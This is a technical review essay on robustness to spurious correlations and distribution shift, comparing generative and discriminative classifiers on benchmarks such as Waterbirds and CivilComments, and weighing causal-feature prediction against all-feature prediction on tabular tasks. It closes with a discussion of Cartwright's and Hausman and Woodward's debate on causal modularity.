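The diffusion models were trained from scratch, except that the network that compresses their input images was pretrained on other data. When Li and colleagues replaced this network with a simple compression fitted to each training set, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, while accuracy at the new Camelyon17 hospital rose from 90.8% to 93.8%. Pretraining may therefore account for some of the Waterbirds gain, the largest in the table, though 61.7% is still nearly twice the ERM score.

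### Two linear classifiers on Gaussian data

Li and colleagues then turned to artificial data, where they could vary each feature separately. The label y is −1 or +1, and an input has three parts:

- a core feature, normally distributed around y with standard deviation σ
- a spurious feature, equal to y·B with probability 0.9 and to −y·B otherwise
- 1,024 noise features with the same distribution for both labels

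The generative classifier is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which fits a mean for each label, μ₊ and μ₋, and a shared covariance matrix Σ. Its weights are w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋). The discriminative classifier is logistic regression, which fits p(y|x) directly. When a linear boundary can separate the training classes, logistic regression finds the one with the widest margin. With over a thousand noise features and few examples, it can widen that margin by using chance patterns in the training data.

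At σ = 0.15, the core feature alone is enough for almost perfect classification. LDA and logistic regression did about equally well on data like the training set, but LDA did much better on the minority group, where the spurious feature points to the wrong class. LDA gave that feature almost no weight after 16 training examples, while logistic regression needed thousands to reduce the feature's weight and also put more weight on the noise.

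LDA's weights explain the difference. Since the features are independent given the label, LDA weights each one by the gap between its two class means divided by its variance. For the core feature this is 2/σ². For the spurious feature the gap is 1.6B and the variance 0.36B², which gives 4.4/B. If B is 1 and σ is 0.15, the weights are 89 and 4.4, so the core feature decides nearly every case. If σ is 0.6, the weights are 5.6 and 4.4, and a minority example is classified correctly only if its core feature lies at least 0.8 on the correct side of zero, which happens 63% of the time. A classifier that used the core feature alone would be right 95% of the time.

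When Li and colleagues raised σ to 0.6, LDA did consistently worse than logistic regression on both kinds of data, partly because LDA assumes the two-valued spurious feature is normally distributed. That feature actually contributes log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 to the log-odds, half of what LDA assigns. Logistic regression can represent the correct value, and with unlimited data it would classify 84% of the minority group correctly.

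A further comparison of logistic regression and LDA varied B and the noise, using 32 training examples. With little noise, logistic regression did better on both data like the training set and the minority group. With a lot of noise, LDA did better on both. In between, logistic regression did better on data like the training set and LDA did better on the minority group, much as in CelebA and CivilComments. LDA gives more weight to features that vary little within a class, which helps only when the core feature is the one that varies little.

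### With unlimited data the advantage disappears

These results do not by themselves support the causal argument, even though the classifier models p(x|y), the direction in which a label produces an image. If a generative model has learned p(x|y) and p(y) exactly, Bayes' rule gives p(y|x), the posterior of the training distribution. A sufficiently flexible discriminative network, trained on unlimited data with the usual log loss, learns the same posterior. In the earlier example with shape and colour, both models would follow colour and fail when the colours were reversed.

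The spurious correlation enters through p(m|y), the factor that an intervention on M would delete. A plain class-conditional generator learns p(x|y) as an average over M, so this factor stays in the model at test time. Modularity therefore cannot explain the gain, which must come from differences in how the two kinds of model learn from limited data and in the errors they make. Li and colleagues also attribute the gain to an inductive bias. They wrote of "causal and spurious" features in the abstract of a 2024 workshop version, but changed this to "core and spurious" in the later paper.

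The equivalence also suggests that a generative classifier should help when the core features determine the label but training data is limited. In Waterbirds, the bird determines the label whatever the background, so the correct posterior ignores it. But a classifier must learn this from 4,795 training images, only 240 of which break the usual pairing of bird and background, so a method that learns more from each image has an advantage. If the core features leave the label uncertain, the correct posterior also uses the background, and a better generator will match that use more closely.

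Older theory, going back to Efron in 1975, supports the same conclusion. As Kasa, Gupta and colleagues summarize it in *Generative or Discriminative?*, generative classifiers in simple linear settings need fewer examples than discriminative ones but have a higher error once data are plentiful.

### Group labels, pretrained features and cost

Training everything from scratch is a fair test of the objective, but few engineers work that way. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and ERM scored 73.8% on the worst Waterbirds group. That closes most of the gap between ERM's 32.2% from scratch and the generative classifier's 79.4%, without changing the objective.

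Pretraining doesn't always help so much. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) kept four pretrained networks frozen and trained only a final layer on Waterbirds and CelebA. Worst-group accuracy under ERM ranged from 20% to 84% across settings. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports that a version of CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned images, scored 47.2% on the worst Waterbirds group without any training on the task. On CelebA, Li and colleagues found that a pretrained ResNet-50 did better than one trained from scratch but much worse than their generative classifier.

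Group labels can help more. Group DRO minimizes the loss of whichever group is currently doing worst, so it needs a group label for every training example. With the frozen networks in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, methods designed for robustness, including a version of Group DRO, averaged between 63% and 95% on the worst group. Kirichenko and colleagues also fine-tuned their pretrained ResNet-50 by ERM on a version of Waterbirds with no link between bird and background. It scored 91.9% on the worst group, 12.5 points above the generative classifier, though pretraining probably accounts for part of that gap. Jo, Kim and colleagues point out in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) that group labels are often unavailable for a full training set, but someone who has them may have little reason to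 prefer the generative method.

Diffusion classifiers also need much more compute than a ResNet. With two labels and 100 noise samples, classifying one image takes 200 passes through the diffusion network, while a ResNet needs one. For FMoW, which has many more labels, Li and colleagues used 100 samples per label and then 400 more for each of the five best candidates. They call the compute needed for diffusion classifiers "currently impractically high". On 100 ImageNet classes, Chen and colleagues measured about 415,000 billion operations per image for a diffusion classifier and 4.1 billion for a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 was also slightly more accurate, with 91.9% compared to 90.3%.

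Autoregressive image models need less computation because they calculate a likelihood in one pass. The version by Chen and colleagues reduced computation by a factor of 89 and lost about one point of accuracy. It still needed over a thousand times as much computation as the ResNet.

### Later tests on images

Chen and colleagues' classifier needed less compute than the diffusion classifier but was less robust. On sketches of the same 100 classes, it scored 34.0%, against 53.7% for the diffusion classifier and 45.5% for the ResNet-50. Chen and colleagues concluded that the robustness of diffusion classifiers probably comes from training on noisy images rather than from the generative objective.

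*Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification* (Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk, 2026) offers another explanation. Most autoregressive models predict the pieces of an image in a fixed order, and the predicted label can depend on that order. Sudakov and colleagues trained a model to work in any order and averaged its log-likelihoods over 20 random orders. The largest version scored 45.9% on sketches of all thousand ImageNet classes, compared with 36.7% for a diffusion classifier of similar size and 35.4% for DINOv2, a strong discriminative model. So training to remove noise can't be the only way to make a classifier robust, although this model was also trained on slightly perturbed images.

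Sudakov and colleagues also repeated three of Li and colleagues' benchmarks, training models from scratch and selecting them in the same way. The table gives accuracy after the shift for the larger of their two model sizes.

| Classifier | Camelyon17 | CelebA | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.8% | 35.9% | 14.0% |
| Diffusion | 52.5% | 59.6% | 27.4% |
| Autoregressive, fixed order | 50.1% | 59.4% | 18.9% |
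| Autoregressive, averaged over orders | 76.3% | 63.9% | 27.3% |

The gains on CelebA and FMoW hold up, but the diffusion model's gain on Camelyon17 does not. A discriminative network with a modified loss did better on that benchmark, at 67.7%. For ERM, Sudakov and colleagues used vision transformers, which did much worse than the ResNets in the original study. Those ResNets reached 78.3% at the new hospital, as high as any model in the newer comparison. On Camelyon17, architecture seems to matter at least as much as the choice between modeling p(x|y) and p(y|x).

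### A dispute about text

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) make the most direct challenge in *Generative vs Discriminative?*. They object that LDA can be solved with an exact formula while logistic regression requires a search, so comparing the two mixes the effect of the objective with that of the fitting method. They trained two small neural networks of nearly equal size, with 17,410 and 18,440 parameters, by the same procedure on similar artificial data. The discriminative network had the higher worst-group accuracy at every amount of data. Adding noise features reduced the generative network almost to guessing, whereas more noise had favoured the generative classifier in Li and colleagues' experiments.

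This comparison is flawed because the generative network cannot represent the distribution of the spurious feature, however long it trains. Given the label, that feature clusters around two values, one for the majority and one for the minority, but the network models each feature, given the label and the features before it, with a single bell curve. The discriminative network does not have this restriction. The failure may therefore be due more to this kind of density model than to generative classification in general. A second pair of models, built from transformers, gave the same result but also used single bell curves.

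To test real language, Kasa and colleagues had a language model rewrite film-review sentences in the style of Gen Z or Shakespeare, and made style correlate with sentiment in the training data. At a 90/10 split, worst-group accuracy was near zero for a generative classifier based on GPT-2 and about 27% for the discriminative classifier BERT. They report overall accuracy of about 90% for both. That figure can't come from a test set in which the four combinations of style and sentiment are equally common, because near-zero accuracy on one of them would limit the GPT-2 classifier to about 75% overall.

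They also used CivilComments, where their results contradict those of Li and colleagues. The table shows worst-group accuracy for models of three sizes trained from scratch and for pretrained models.

| Classifier | 3 million parameters | 30 million | 120 million | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, p(y\|x) | 38.1% | 43.3% | 42.2% | 44.8% |
| GPT-2, label before text | 0.0% | 27.1% | 36.7% | 32.8% |
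| GPT-2, label after text | 3.8% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 40.6% |

The model with the zero has an overall accuracy of 88.6% and an F1 score, another measure of accuracy, that a program would get by calling every comment neutral, so the zero is not evidence of a demographic shortcut. The larger models are more informative, and among them the generative classifier trails BERT by 5 to 16 points.

Differences in set-up could explain some of the conflict. Kasa and colleagues chose models by a score that gives common labels more weight, while Li and colleagues weighted both labels equally. Kasa and colleagues also describe the labels as equally likely, but their scoring formula begins with the label marker, which would bring p(y) back into the decision. Both of their choices favour "neutral" and so lower accuracy on toxic comments. Their generative models classified 88% to 90% of all comments correctly,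 compared with 79.8% for Li and colleagues' model.

The threshold does less to explain the last row. The model there, a GPT-2 that reads the text and then predicts the label, has the same design as the one that scored 35.4% for Li and colleagues, 26 points behind their generative classifier. Here, at 120 million parameters, it is 17 points ahead of the generative classifier. Varying the threshold while holding the trained models fixed would show how much of each gap comes from calling more comments toxic, but neither group did this.

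## The case for training on all available features

A feature can be useful in a new setting without being invariant. In the earlier example, shape agrees with the label in 80% of images everywhere, and colour agrees with it in 90% of the training images. If that 90% falls to 85% in a new setting, a classifier that follows colour is still right more often than one that follows shape. Following shape is more accurate only if colour's agreement with the label drops below 80%. If most real shifts are mild, as sceptics of invariance expect, a method that discards every unstable feature loses accuracy to prevent a rare failure.

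Discarding features can also make the remaining ones less reliable. Suppose a classifier uses income, but not state rules, to predict whether a family receives food stamps. Among low-income families, 60% receive them in states with generous rules and 20% in states with strict rules. In the training region, 80% of low-income families live under generous rules, so 52% receive food stamps. In a new region, only 30% live under generous rules, so 32% receive food stamps. The relation between low income and food stamps has changed, even though income is a cause of receiving them.

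Now suppose the data include a feature that is not a cause, such as public health insurance, which generous states give to all these families and strict states to none. In both regions, 60% of insured families and 20% of uninsured ones then receive food stamps. A classifier that uses only income predicts food stamps for every family and is right 52% of the time in the first region and 32% in the second. One that also uses insurance is right 64% and 74% of the time.

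### Sixteen tasks with tabular data

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt compared models trained only on causes of the label with models trained on every available feature. They used 16 classification tasks on tabular data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a benchmark by Gardner and colleagues (2023). Each task has natural environments, and Nastl and Hardt tested the models in one that was left out of training. For example, they tested income models trained on other parts of the United States on New England, unemployment models on people without a high school diploma, and hospital mortality models on patients insured by Medicare.

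Nastl and Hardt sorted the features by hand, drawing on published research, government sources and the advice of a medical practitioner:

- A causal feature almost certainly affects the label, and it is hard to argue that the label affects the feature.
- An arguably causal feature meets that standard, or affects the label but may also be affected by it, or plausibly affects the label.
- An anticausal feature is almost certainly an effect of the label, and it is hard to argue for the reverse.

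In the diabetes task, the label is whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes, and the environments are racial groups. Nastl and Hardt counted sex, education, marital status and former smoking as causal. They counted obesity, diet, exercise, alcohol and current smoking as only arguably causal, since a diagnosis gives people a reason to change their habits and insulin therapy can increase their weight. They classed high blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease and strokes as anticausal because diabetes raises the risk of them. They also classed health insurance as anticausal, because the cost of treatment encourages people to get insured.

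Only 5 of the 7,491 features in the hospital mortality task were causal, while 39 of the 40 in the sepsis task were at least arguably causal.

They trained several neural networks for tabular data on each set of features, along with tree ensembles such as XGBoost, which adds decision trees one at a time to correct earlier errors. They also trained models with methods designed for distribution shift, including Group DRO and, where the data allowed, IRM and other causally motivated methods. They tried 50 settings of each method and kept the one with the best validation accuracy in the training environments. In total, they trained 42,000 models for the main results.

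### What the extra features added

Models trained on all features had the highest accuracy in all 16 tasks, both in the training environments and in the new one, up to the margin of error. Models trained on the arguably causal features also did better than those trained on the causal ones in all 16 tasks, again up to the margin of error. In seven tasks, models limited to causal features did little more than predict the most common label.

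Nastl and Hardt's results give little support for accepting the lower accuracy of causal features in exchange for a smaller drop between environments. The drop was significantly smaller with all features in seven tasks. It was smaller with causal features only for hospital mortality, where the model achieved this by predicting the most common label.

Much of the difference seems to come from the strict definition of a cause. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) used the same grouping of features on some of the TableShift tasks. The table shows average accuracy in new environments. REx, a relative of IRM, penalizes differences in loss between environments.

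| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

With XGBoost, adding the arguably causal features raises accuracy by 6.8 points, and adding all the others raises it by another 0.3. For three of the five methods, adding those other features slightly lowers accuracy. These figures are averages over five random settings per method, without tuning, so the small differences mean little. The large gain comes from features that may well be causes, so the results are much stronger evidence against keeping only the most certain causes than for adding features that clearly aren't causes.

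Nastl and Hardt found that removing a single non-causal feature sometimes reduced accuracy in new environments noticeably. This happened with marital status in the income task and with opinions on subjects such as abortion and gun control in the voting task. They suggest that such features indicate a person's social and economic circumstances, much as insurance indicated the state's rules in the example above.

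They also drew 500 random subsets of features for each of 14 tasks. A subset significantly beat the full set in only one task, which was to predict whether a student would answer a question correctly on the first attempt, with schools as the environments. Accuracy at new schools improved when the model was not given the skill that the question tested, although the skill is clearly a cause of success. The mix of skills differs considerably between schools, so the models may have had too few examples of the skills that the new schools tested.

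### IRM and similar methods on the eight suitable tasks

Nastl and Hardt tested IRM, REx, Ahuja and colleagues' combination of IRM with an information bottleneck, and two other causally motivated methods on the eight tasks that had at least two training environments with enough data for them. None of these methods improved on standard models trained on the arguably causal features on any task. Their accuracy usually fell between that of standard models trained on causal features and that of standard models trained on arguably causal ones. Nastl and Hardt suggest that the methods may have found features similar to the hand-selected ones, or may simply have been poor predictors.

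Results from Reddy and colleagues favour the second explanation for IRM. After tuning on five data sets, IRM averaged 65.5% accuracy in new environments, against 80.9% for an ordinary neural network and 79.6% for Group DRO. On the diabetes data set, it averaged 42.5% even in the training environments, worse than always giving the more common label, and its accuracy varied widely between runs. On three other data sets, its accuracy was the same to two decimal places in all five runs, as it would be if the model always gave the same answer. These look like failures of training, so they are weak evidence about how well invariant features would have predicted the label.

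Both groups chose settings by accuracy in the training environments, which puts IRM at a disadvantage because IRM often gives up accuracy on familiar data to gain robustness. Grunenwald and colleagues had instead chosen IRM's penalty by accuracy on shifted data.

Nastl and Hardt also ran invariant causal prediction, a method by Peters and colleagues that searches for sets of variables with a stable relation to the label. They could use it on six tasks. On four of them it rejected every subset of the features, which suggests that none of the available sets had the invariance the method needs. It identified only two causes, both for unemployment, and Nastl and Hardt regard one of these, a record of recent work, as an effect of unemployment.

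They stress that their results contradict only the expectation that data like these meet the assumptions of causal theory, not the theory itself. They also give a theoretical reason for using all features. If every environment is a positive reweighting of the others, they write, the classifier with the fewest errors in one has the fewest errors in all. This is true when the weights depend only on the features, because p(y|x) then stays the same. It can fail when the weights also depend on the label. For example, suppose colour matches the label in 90% of images. Weighting those images by 1/9 and the others by 9 reduces the agreement to 10%, and the classifier that was best before the change is then wrong 90% of the time.

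### The reply

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, argue that the "causal" features in Nastl and Hardt's study were often not stable enough to test the theory. They took three tasks with the largest gaps between models trained on causal features and models trained on all features, and used Nastl and Hardt's own measurements of how much each feature's relation to the label changed between environments. In the income task, this relation changed greatly for place of birth and race, both labelled causal. The same was true of age and difficulties with memory or sight in a task about public health insurance. For many non-causal features, the relation changed little or not at all, so a model with access to them could be expected to do better.

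Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the causal labels were wrong or unmeasured variables affected both the features and the label. The food stamp example illustrates a third possibility. Modularity keeps the distribution of the label fixed given all of its direct causes, but not given each cause alone. The relation between low income and food stamps was unstable because the mix of state rules changed, while the effect of income under each set of rules stayed the same. This supports their broader point that a list of observed causes is not the complete mechanism.

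They also criticize Nastl and Hardt for not checking the stability of features before including them. However, an engineer can't check stability in an environment that has no labels yet. Invariant causal prediction and IRM try to check it across the training environments, but those methods did not help on these tasks.

To show when causal features do win, Machlanski and colleagues simulated data from

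y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise

Here x is the causal feature, r is a list of non-causal features with weights b, and s sets the strength and direction of the relation between r and y. The training data have s = 1. Linear regression on all features does better than regression on x alone when the test data also have s = 1, but worse when they have s = −1.

The size of each error is easy to work out if the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the noise has variance 1, and there is plenty of data. Let B be the sum of the squared weights in b. The average squared errors are then

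all features: 1 + (1 − s)²·B

causal feature only: 1 + s²·B

At s = 1 these are 1 and 1 + B, and at s = −1 they are 1 + 4B and 1 + B. They are equal at s = ½ for any B. The non-causal relation therefore has to lose more than half its strength before discarding it helps, which fits the sceptics' claim that a modest shift is not enough.

The simulation shows that stable features outperform unstable ones, but it does not show that the stable features are the causal ones. In the equation, r contributes to y in the same way as x does, so calling r non-causal is an assumption about where the equation came from.

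Machlanski and colleagues add that a non-causal relation may be stable across the few environments in a study and still fail elsewhere. Nastl and Hardt describe such a case, in which researchers used records of pneumonia patients at 78 hospitals to build a model for identifying those who could safely stay at home. In the data, patients with asthma were less likely to die than others because hospitals sent them to intensive care, where they received aggressive treatment. The pattern helped predict deaths in hospital, but would have been dangerous as a guide to who should stay at home. Testing the model on another hospital with the same policy would not have revealed the problem.

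### Causes of the label and effects of the label

The causal features in Nastl and Hardt's study are causes of the label. The study is therefore a fair test of the advice to predict from direct causes, but not of the proposals by Zhang and colleagues or Li and colleagues, who treat the input as an effect of the label. Under that assumption, a classifier limited to causes of the label could not use any of the pixels in a picture of a handwritten digit.

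Five of the 16 tasks had anticausal features. Models trained only on these features did no better than a constant prediction in the training environments, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. Yet adding anticausal features to the causal or arguably causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks.

Features can be useless alone but helpful together, because accuracy changes only when the predicted label does. Suppose one person in eight has diabetes, and that obesity and high blood pressure are each three times as common among people with diabetes as among people without it. Suppose also that the two are independent once we know whether a person has diabetes. Either one alone raises the probability of diabetes from 12.5% to 30%, so the best guess is still "no diabetes". Together they raise it to 56%, so the best guess becomes "diabetes".

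The finding that anticausal features help is compatible with the generative position, which relies on effects of the label. But the models in the study were discriminative, so the finding is not evidence that a generative model would use these features better. The poor results in two tasks also show that the relation between a label and its effects can be unstable.

For images, training on all available features means ordinary ERM on the pixels. Without pretraining, this did badly on the worst Waterbirds group. Nastl and Hardt measured overall accuracy and found the same pattern when they weighted the classes equally, but both measures can be high even when a classifier fails on a small subgroup.

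### Hidden causes and the sign consistency test

Reddy and colleagues (ICLR 2026) attribute the success of ERM and of extra features to hidden confounding. A hidden confounder is an unobserved common cause of the features and the label, such as a state's economic policy in the food stamp task. When the confounder's distribution changes between environments, the relation between the observed features and the label can change too. Non-causal features help if they carry information about the confounder.

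In a simulation, a hidden variable U raises x slightly and lowers y strongly, while x raises y. Within each environment y increases with x, but because the average of U differs between environments, a regression on the pooled data shows y decreasing with x. IRM, REx and Group DRO learned similarly misleading trends. Adding summary statistics of x for each environment to the regression's inputs recovered the correct direction of the trend, and adding features that U influences reduced the error further.

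Reddy and colleagues also claim to prove that classifiers must learn relationships specific to each environment. Their central formula is

I(Y;Ŷ) = I(Φ;Y|E) − I(Φ;Y|Ŷ)

I(Y;Ŷ) is the mutual information between the label and the prediction, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Φ stands for the features and E for the environment. The first term on the right is the information that the features contain about the label within an environment. The second is the information in the features that is missing from the prediction.

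The proof has a gap. For features that cause the label, it combines the inequalities I(Φ;E|Y) ≥ I(Φ;E) and I(Y;E) ≥ I(Y;E|Φ). But the differences I(Φ;E|Y) − I(Φ;E) and I(Y;E|Φ) − I(Y;E) are always equal. The first inequality requires this difference to be at least zero and the second requires it to be at most zero, so both can hold only when it is zero. The proof for features that the label causes has the same problem.

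Suppose colour agrees with the label in 90% of images in one environment and 10% in another of equal size. Within each environment, colour gives 0.53 bits of information about the label, but it gives none to a classifier that can't identify which environment an image came from. Learning a separate relationship between colour and label for each environment is therefore useful only if something in the input indicates which one applies.

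The sign consistency test tracks quantities such as the information within an environment as the feature set grows from causal to arguably causal to all features. Each score is the share of comparisons in which a quantity moves in the direction Reddy and colleagues consider beneficial. For information within an environment, XGBoost scores 0.89, IRM 0.78, the ordinary neural network 0.75 and Group DRO 0.69. These scores are consistent with 36 comparisons per method, so XGBoost's would be 32 of 36. They take XGBoost's high score as a reason for its accuracy.

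This is weak evidence. They describe the test as counting changes that accompany a gain in accuracy, but their formula does not include accuracy. Adding features usually increases the information available within an environment, whether or not the classifier becomes more accurate in other environments. IRM also scores higher on the test than the ordinary neural network, although with all features it was 8.4 points less accurate in new environments. Hidden confounders remain a plausible explanation for the benchmark results. Several of the same researchers develop this idea in *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues, 2026), arguing that boosting methods such as XGBoost handle shifts in hidden confounders better than specialized methods do.

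### Image benchmarks

Doubts about specialized methods began with experiments on images. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared many algorithms for unseen environments, including IRM and REx, under the same realistic conditions. According to Nastl and Hardt, none systematically outperformed ERM. Gardner and colleagues reached a similar result for tabular data in 2023. These results call for some caution because Ye and colleagues found that most benchmarks contain mainly one type of shift, and a method designed for reversed correlations can show little benefit where correlations hardly change.

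*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports that methods based on invariant prediction, aligned features or altered training images still do not consistently beat ERM when researchers select models fairly. Ensemble methods do beat it by a large margin. One of these, SWAD, averages a network's weights from different points in its training and needs neither a causal graph nor a search for invariant features.

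Vuong and colleagues attribute the difference to the information each method may discard. To work in every environment, a classifier must be optimal in the training environments, and its features must keep all the information in the input about the invariant causes of the label. Forcing features to look alike across environments can remove some of that information. With only a few training environments, nobody can verify that the remaining features are the invariant ones. They argue that ensembles help a model keep more of the information it needs. Their explanation supports the sceptics' view that discarding information is risky, but it also means that plain ERM is not the best available choice on these benchmarks.

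Vuong and colleagues also designed a method that aligns features within separate subspaces to avoid losing this information, and report that it did best in all their experiments. Nastl and Hardt themselves point to promising results for causal methods on two image tasks, including recognizing wild animals in photographs. They leave it to supporters of causal methods to produce more real data sets on which those methods succeed.

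## What modularity requires and where it fails

The four positions differ in how far they assume the world divides into mechanisms that can change separately. Zhang and colleagues assume it for everything that produces the input. Invariant causal prediction assumes it only for the mechanism that produces the label, and a generative classifier without a graph does not assume it. The dispute is hard to follow because researchers use "modularity" and related terms for three different claims: autonomy, independence of mechanisms, and sparse shifts.

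### Autonomy, independence and sparse shifts

Autonomy is modularity in the sense used so far, meaning that an intervention changes one mechanism without changing the others. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosophers Daniel Hausman and James Woodward have defended versions of this idea.

Independence of mechanisms is the claim that one mechanism contains no information about another. Parascandolo, Kilbertus and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms*, give an exact version. A string of bits describes each mechanism, and K(a) is the length of the shortest program that generates the string a. The information that mechanisms a and b share is then

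I(a : b) = K(a) + K(b) − K(a,b)

The mechanisms are independent if this quantity is zero, up to a constant, meaning that a joint description of them is no shorter than separate descriptions. No general procedure can compute K, so researchers rely on indirect evidence, such as Schölkopf and colleagues' comparison of causal and anticausal data sets.

The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis holds that small changes in a distribution tend to come from changes in only a few mechanisms (Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues, 2022, *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models*). Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, add that the changes are sparse "in the appropriate semantic space". For example, moving a digit changes one variable if the description includes position, but it can change hundreds if the description is a list of pixels.

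One of the three claims can hold while another fails. If a camera maker designs a lens to correct the flaws of a particular sensor, the lens design contains information about the sensor. A photographer can still replace the lens without altering the sensor, so autonomy holds but independence fails. If a hospital buys a new scanner, opens a cancer ward and adopts new diagnostic criteria in the same month, each change may leave the other mechanisms alone, as autonomy requires, but the combined shift is not sparse.

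The intervention derivation needs only autonomy, and only for interventions on M. Independence is a reason to presume autonomy but does not guarantee it. The derivation gives the correct posterior when someone has changed M and nothing else. A new hospital may not meet that condition even if the sparse shift hypothesis holds, because the one mechanism that changed could be the label's own.

### Cartwright's toaster

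The philosopher Nancy Cartwright denies that causal systems are modular in general. In *Modularity* (2001), she distinguishes two ways in which an effect might be separately changeable. In Pearl's version, there could be another system with the same laws, except that a new law fixes the effect at a chosen value. In the other version, every effect already has a cause of its own, which can move it through its whole range without affecting anything else in the system. She argues mainly against this second version and considers only linear, deterministic systems.

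Her main example is a toaster. Heat expands a sensor, which closes a circuit. An electromagnet then pulls a catch, releasing a lever that pushes the rack open and breaks the circuit. A bolt joins the rack to the lever, so the rack must move with it. The lever causes the rack to move, but no separate cause could move the rack while the lever stays still.

A second example is a device that works only in a vacuum, inside a case that nobody can open without disturbing every part at once. If causation required modularity, either nobody could build such a device or its parts would not cause one another to move. Cartwright finds both conclusions implausible.

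Hausman's defence, as Cartwright presents it, is that the complete cause of the rack's movement includes the lever, helping factors such as the bolt, and the absence of disturbances. Two effects may share a main cause but are unlikely to share all of these. Cartwright replies that the bolt is part of the design that makes the toaster's laws what they are, so it does not count as another cause operating under those laws. Disturbances don't support Hausman's defence either, because they often destroy the connection between cause and effect instead of changing the effect's value.

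Pearl defends modularity by arguing that without it, a question such as "what would have happened if this variable had been different?" has no definite answer. Cartwright accepts that Pearl's rules give definite answers but points out that other rules would too. She argues that even if Pearl's method of judging causal claims works only in modular systems, other systems may still contain causes.

The toaster is a weaker counterexample to Pearl's version of modularity, the one the intervention derivation uses. Someone could remove the bolt and move the rack by hand, and the lever would still break the circuit. Cartwright's more general objection to this version is that there are no grounds for assuming the right alternative arrangement is always possible.

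A longer exchange concerned the causal Markov condition, which states that once a variable's direct causes are known, it is independent of everything it does not affect. Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, argued that anyone who holds that people can use causes to manipulate their effects must also accept this condition. Cartwright (2002), in *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition, and any link between the two*, rejected the argument. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), Hausman and Woodward conceded that her comments had exposed gaps, and they rebuilt their central argument. Later that year, in *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition*, they added that violations of the condition would conflict with the widely shared expectation that correlations do not arise spontaneously. Cartwright (2006), in *From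 metaphysics to method*, replied that their proof was invalid. She also objected that its premise was only that a relation is causal if it passes a certain kind of test, which is not a claim about manipulating effects. Philosophers still disagree about whether modularity implies the Markov condition.

A causal classifier depends on both the Markov condition, which justifies writing the joint distribution as p(y) · p(z) · p(m) · p(x|y,z,m), and modularity, which justifies deleting p(m) after an intervention. The filter that kept long romances and short thrillers shows how data can violate this factorization even when every mechanism is intact. But a classifier only needs one kind of change, in one kind of system, to leave the other mechanisms unchanged, so neither principle has to hold everywhere. Cartwright allows that a standard method may be enough within some range of cases, provided there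 is strong assurance that the case at hand falls within it.

### Conditions for a classifier

For a classifier of images, that assurance comes down to five conditions.

1. The intervention affects the image only through M. A hospital that replaces its scanner may also retrain the staff who position the patients, and their new habits change the images too.
2. The intervention does not alter the label or Z. Moving a finished picture of a digit towards the edge of the frame leaves the handwriting alone, but asking people to write near the edge of the page may make their digits narrower. Cropping a street scene can alter the label by removing the bicycle it refers to.
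3. No omitted cause of the image shifts at the same time. The hospital with the new scanner may also have older patients, whose bones look different.
4. The variables have a workable level of detail. If M is "land or water", then "water" covers both calm lakes and breaking surf, and the images it produces depend on the mixture.
5. M does not change how the label shows in the image. Some hares are brown in summer and white in winter, so photographs taken in summer do not show what the season does to this species.

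The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention that meets the first condition as "surgical". Its example of a failure is a drug that does nothing by itself, but whose patients recover more often because treatment has a placebo effect. Cartwright points out that medical researchers usually handle this problem by giving the control group a dummy treatment with the same placebo effect and comparing the groups, rather than by finding a cleaner way to deliver the drug. If treatment shortens an illness by three days and a dummy pill shortens it by one, the drug accounts for two. A failure of the first condition can therefore be corrected if someone can measure the effect that comes through the other route. In the scanner example, engineers would have to find out how much of the change in the images comes from the way the staff now position patients.

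Omitted causes are harder to deal with because they may be unknown. Suppose a shadow on an X-ray is a sign of disease but is also common in healthy old people. If the patients at a new hospital are older, a shadow there is weaker evidence of disease. In a model that includes age, only the distribution of ages has changed and the mechanism for the image has stayed the same, but if the model omits age, p(x|y,z,m) appears to have changed. Whether modularity holds therefore depends partly on which variables the modeller includes.

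The choice of variables can also decide whether a shift counts as a new causal link. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, represent a new tax's effect on demand for a product as a new arrow in the graph. Another modeller could say that the tax was always a cause of demand but had been zero until then, so the mechanism is unchanged and the tax has taken a value outside its previous range. Neither description makes demand under the new tax easier to predict from old data.

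The derivation does not require the condition about how the label shows in the image. The mechanism p(x|y,z,m) can include any interaction between label and nuisance factor, including one in which hares turn white in winter and foxes stay red. The condition matters when a model learns the effect of the label at some values of M and reuses it at others. Deep CAMA's fine-tuning does this when it freezes the features for the label and updates only the networks for M. The model could learn from unlabelled winter photographs that snow covers the ground, but it would probably struggle to learn that one species has changed colour and another has not.

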